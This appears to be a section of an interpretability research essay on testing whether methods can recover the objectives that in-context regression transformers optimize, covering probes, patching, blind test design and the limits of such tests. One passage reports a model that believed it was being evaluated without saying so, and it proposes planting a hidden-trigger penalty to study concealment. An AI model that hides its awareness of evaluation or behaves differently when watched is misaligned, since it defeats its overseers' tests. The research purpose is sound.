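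Probes can test whether the activations encode a candidate quantity, such as the ridge solution for a particular penalty. The contexts must vary in curvature for probes to distinguish between these solutions. If $s$ is 5 in every context, ridge regression with penalty 1 recovers 5/6 of the true weight and ridge regression with penalty 5 recovers 1/2. The second solution is always 0.6 times the first, so a linear probe will decode one as well as the other.

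Even a precise probe shows only a correlation between activations and a quantity. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) contrasts probing with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and measures the effect on the output. In a regression network, the experimenter can calculate the expected effect in advance.

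In the running example with two identical linear layers, the first layer predicts 5 and changes the context labels from 2 and 4 to the remaining errors, 1/3 and 2/3. The second uses these errors to raise the prediction to 5.83. An experimenter could test this by copying the original labels back into the context tokens between the layers, without changing the query token. If the second layer takes a gradient step using whatever errors it receives, it will add another 5 and predict 10. If the prediction stays at 5.83, the second layer must be getting its correction from somewhere else. A probe of the activations before the labels were restored would find the remaining errors in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

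An exact expected value matters because the usual ways of scoring such interventions can mislead. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that patching results depend on how the experimenter corrupts the input and which output they measure. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a common score for proposed circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly produce a behaviour. In 13% to 24% of comparisons between pairs of circuits found by four automated methods, the score favoured the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. They also found such reversals on benchmark networks with known mechanisms. Patching puts the regression network in an unusual state too, because the query token has been updated by one gradient step and the context labels have not, but the gradient-step account still predicts a specific value for it.

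### Networks with different answers

Most of the networks in the first table reduce squared error, so a method that returned "least squares" for every network would score well. A useful test must include networks for which this answer is wrong. One example is the softmax layer proven to take normalized gradient steps on an exponential loss. The test could also include hand-built networks that reduce a Huber loss, although their weights do not come from training.

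The transformers of Raventós and colleagues provide closely matched pairs for testing whether a method detects differences in the prior, because the number of training rules changes while the architecture and training procedure stay the same. Their measure of similarity, the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, could also score a recovered objective. The test contexts should use new rules, since the known-task average and ridge regression differ most on those. The objectives attributed to these networks are inferred from behaviour alone, so they are more useful for comparing two networks than for checking an exact formula.

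A single least-squares loss does not describe every trained network. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) extracts the update rule of transformers trained to classify points from labelled examples. The rule resembles mean shift, a clustering procedure that moves points toward the average of similar points. The same structure appeared in the weights when 30% of the training labels were randomly replaced with wrong ones. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) studies sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. It proves that the forward pass of linear transformers of a certain form is equivalent to optimizing two groups of objectives, so a method that can return only one loss would miss part of what they optimize.

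The test also needs control networks that fit nothing in context, such as the transformers trained on a single fixed dynamical system or networks with random weights. Networks that look up similar examples are a harder control, because their predictions also improve with more data. Von Oswald and colleagues separated lookup from least squares by raising the number of dimensions while keeping the number of examples per dimension constant. The error of well-tuned least squares hardly changed, but that of a similarity-weighted lookup grew.

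Finally, experimenters can edit a linear layer to reverse its objective or give it different targets, and check whether the method detects the change. They should leave out pairs of networks that no method could tell apart, such as one-step classifiers for squared error and cross-entropy, which can have identical weights.

The people applying the method should not know which network is which. They could submit a loss, a prior and a number of steps for each network, and the organizers could score each submission by how well it predicts the network's outputs after relabelling, patching or repeated runs. Scoring predictions would avoid penalizing someone for a different but equivalent description.

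### Why passing would not be enough

Regression networks are much easier test cases than the networks that worry safety researchers. Zhao recommends linear regression because its statistically natural answers are known, but for the same reason, anyone who studies such a network will try least squares first. Von Oswald and colleagues had their construction before they compared it with trained weights, and they chose probes to match their proposed algorithm. Nobody has a comparable list of candidates for a language model. Blind testing reduces the advantage of knowing what to look for but can't remove it, since even a blinded participant can see that the network predicts numbers from examples.

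The loss is also unusually simple. The gradient of a quadratic loss is linear, so a few measurements determine how the prediction responds to any value of a label. Because the loss depends only on the context, the experimenter can vary everything it depends on. An objective about the world might depend on things the experimenter hasn't thought to vary, such as the colour of the doors in a maze.

Nothing in these networks hides the objective, either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Such a model might respond differently in a test than in use, which a regression network cannot do. Researchers could plant a limited form of concealment by training a network to use a different penalty whenever a rare pattern appears in the inputs. Varying labels in ordinary contexts would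 miss the second penalty, but a method that reads the weights might find it. Even so, the network would have only a hidden condition and no aim of avoiding detection.

Another problem is that minimizing the inner objective usually lowers the training loss too. Both are squared errors, so a method could appear to recover the inner objective when it has only described the training loss. Test cases are most useful when the two diverge. For instance, transformers trained on dynamical systems also fit false pairs when they are given labelled examples. A method that recovered their inner objective should predict this error from the training sequences and the network, before the network is tested on labelled examples.

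A method's failure on these networks would be more informative than its success. If a method that is supposed to work on any network cannot distinguish squared error from an exponential loss in a small transformer, we would have little reason to trust its account of a language model. A method that succeeds might work only because these networks are small. Some leading teams no longer have complete explanations of large models as their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but has shifted over the past year toward work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

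Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, methods that read mechanisms directly may work on large models too. Recovering objectives would still require more than reading mechanisms, because squared error and penalized correlation explain the one-layer network's single step equally well, even when every weight is known.
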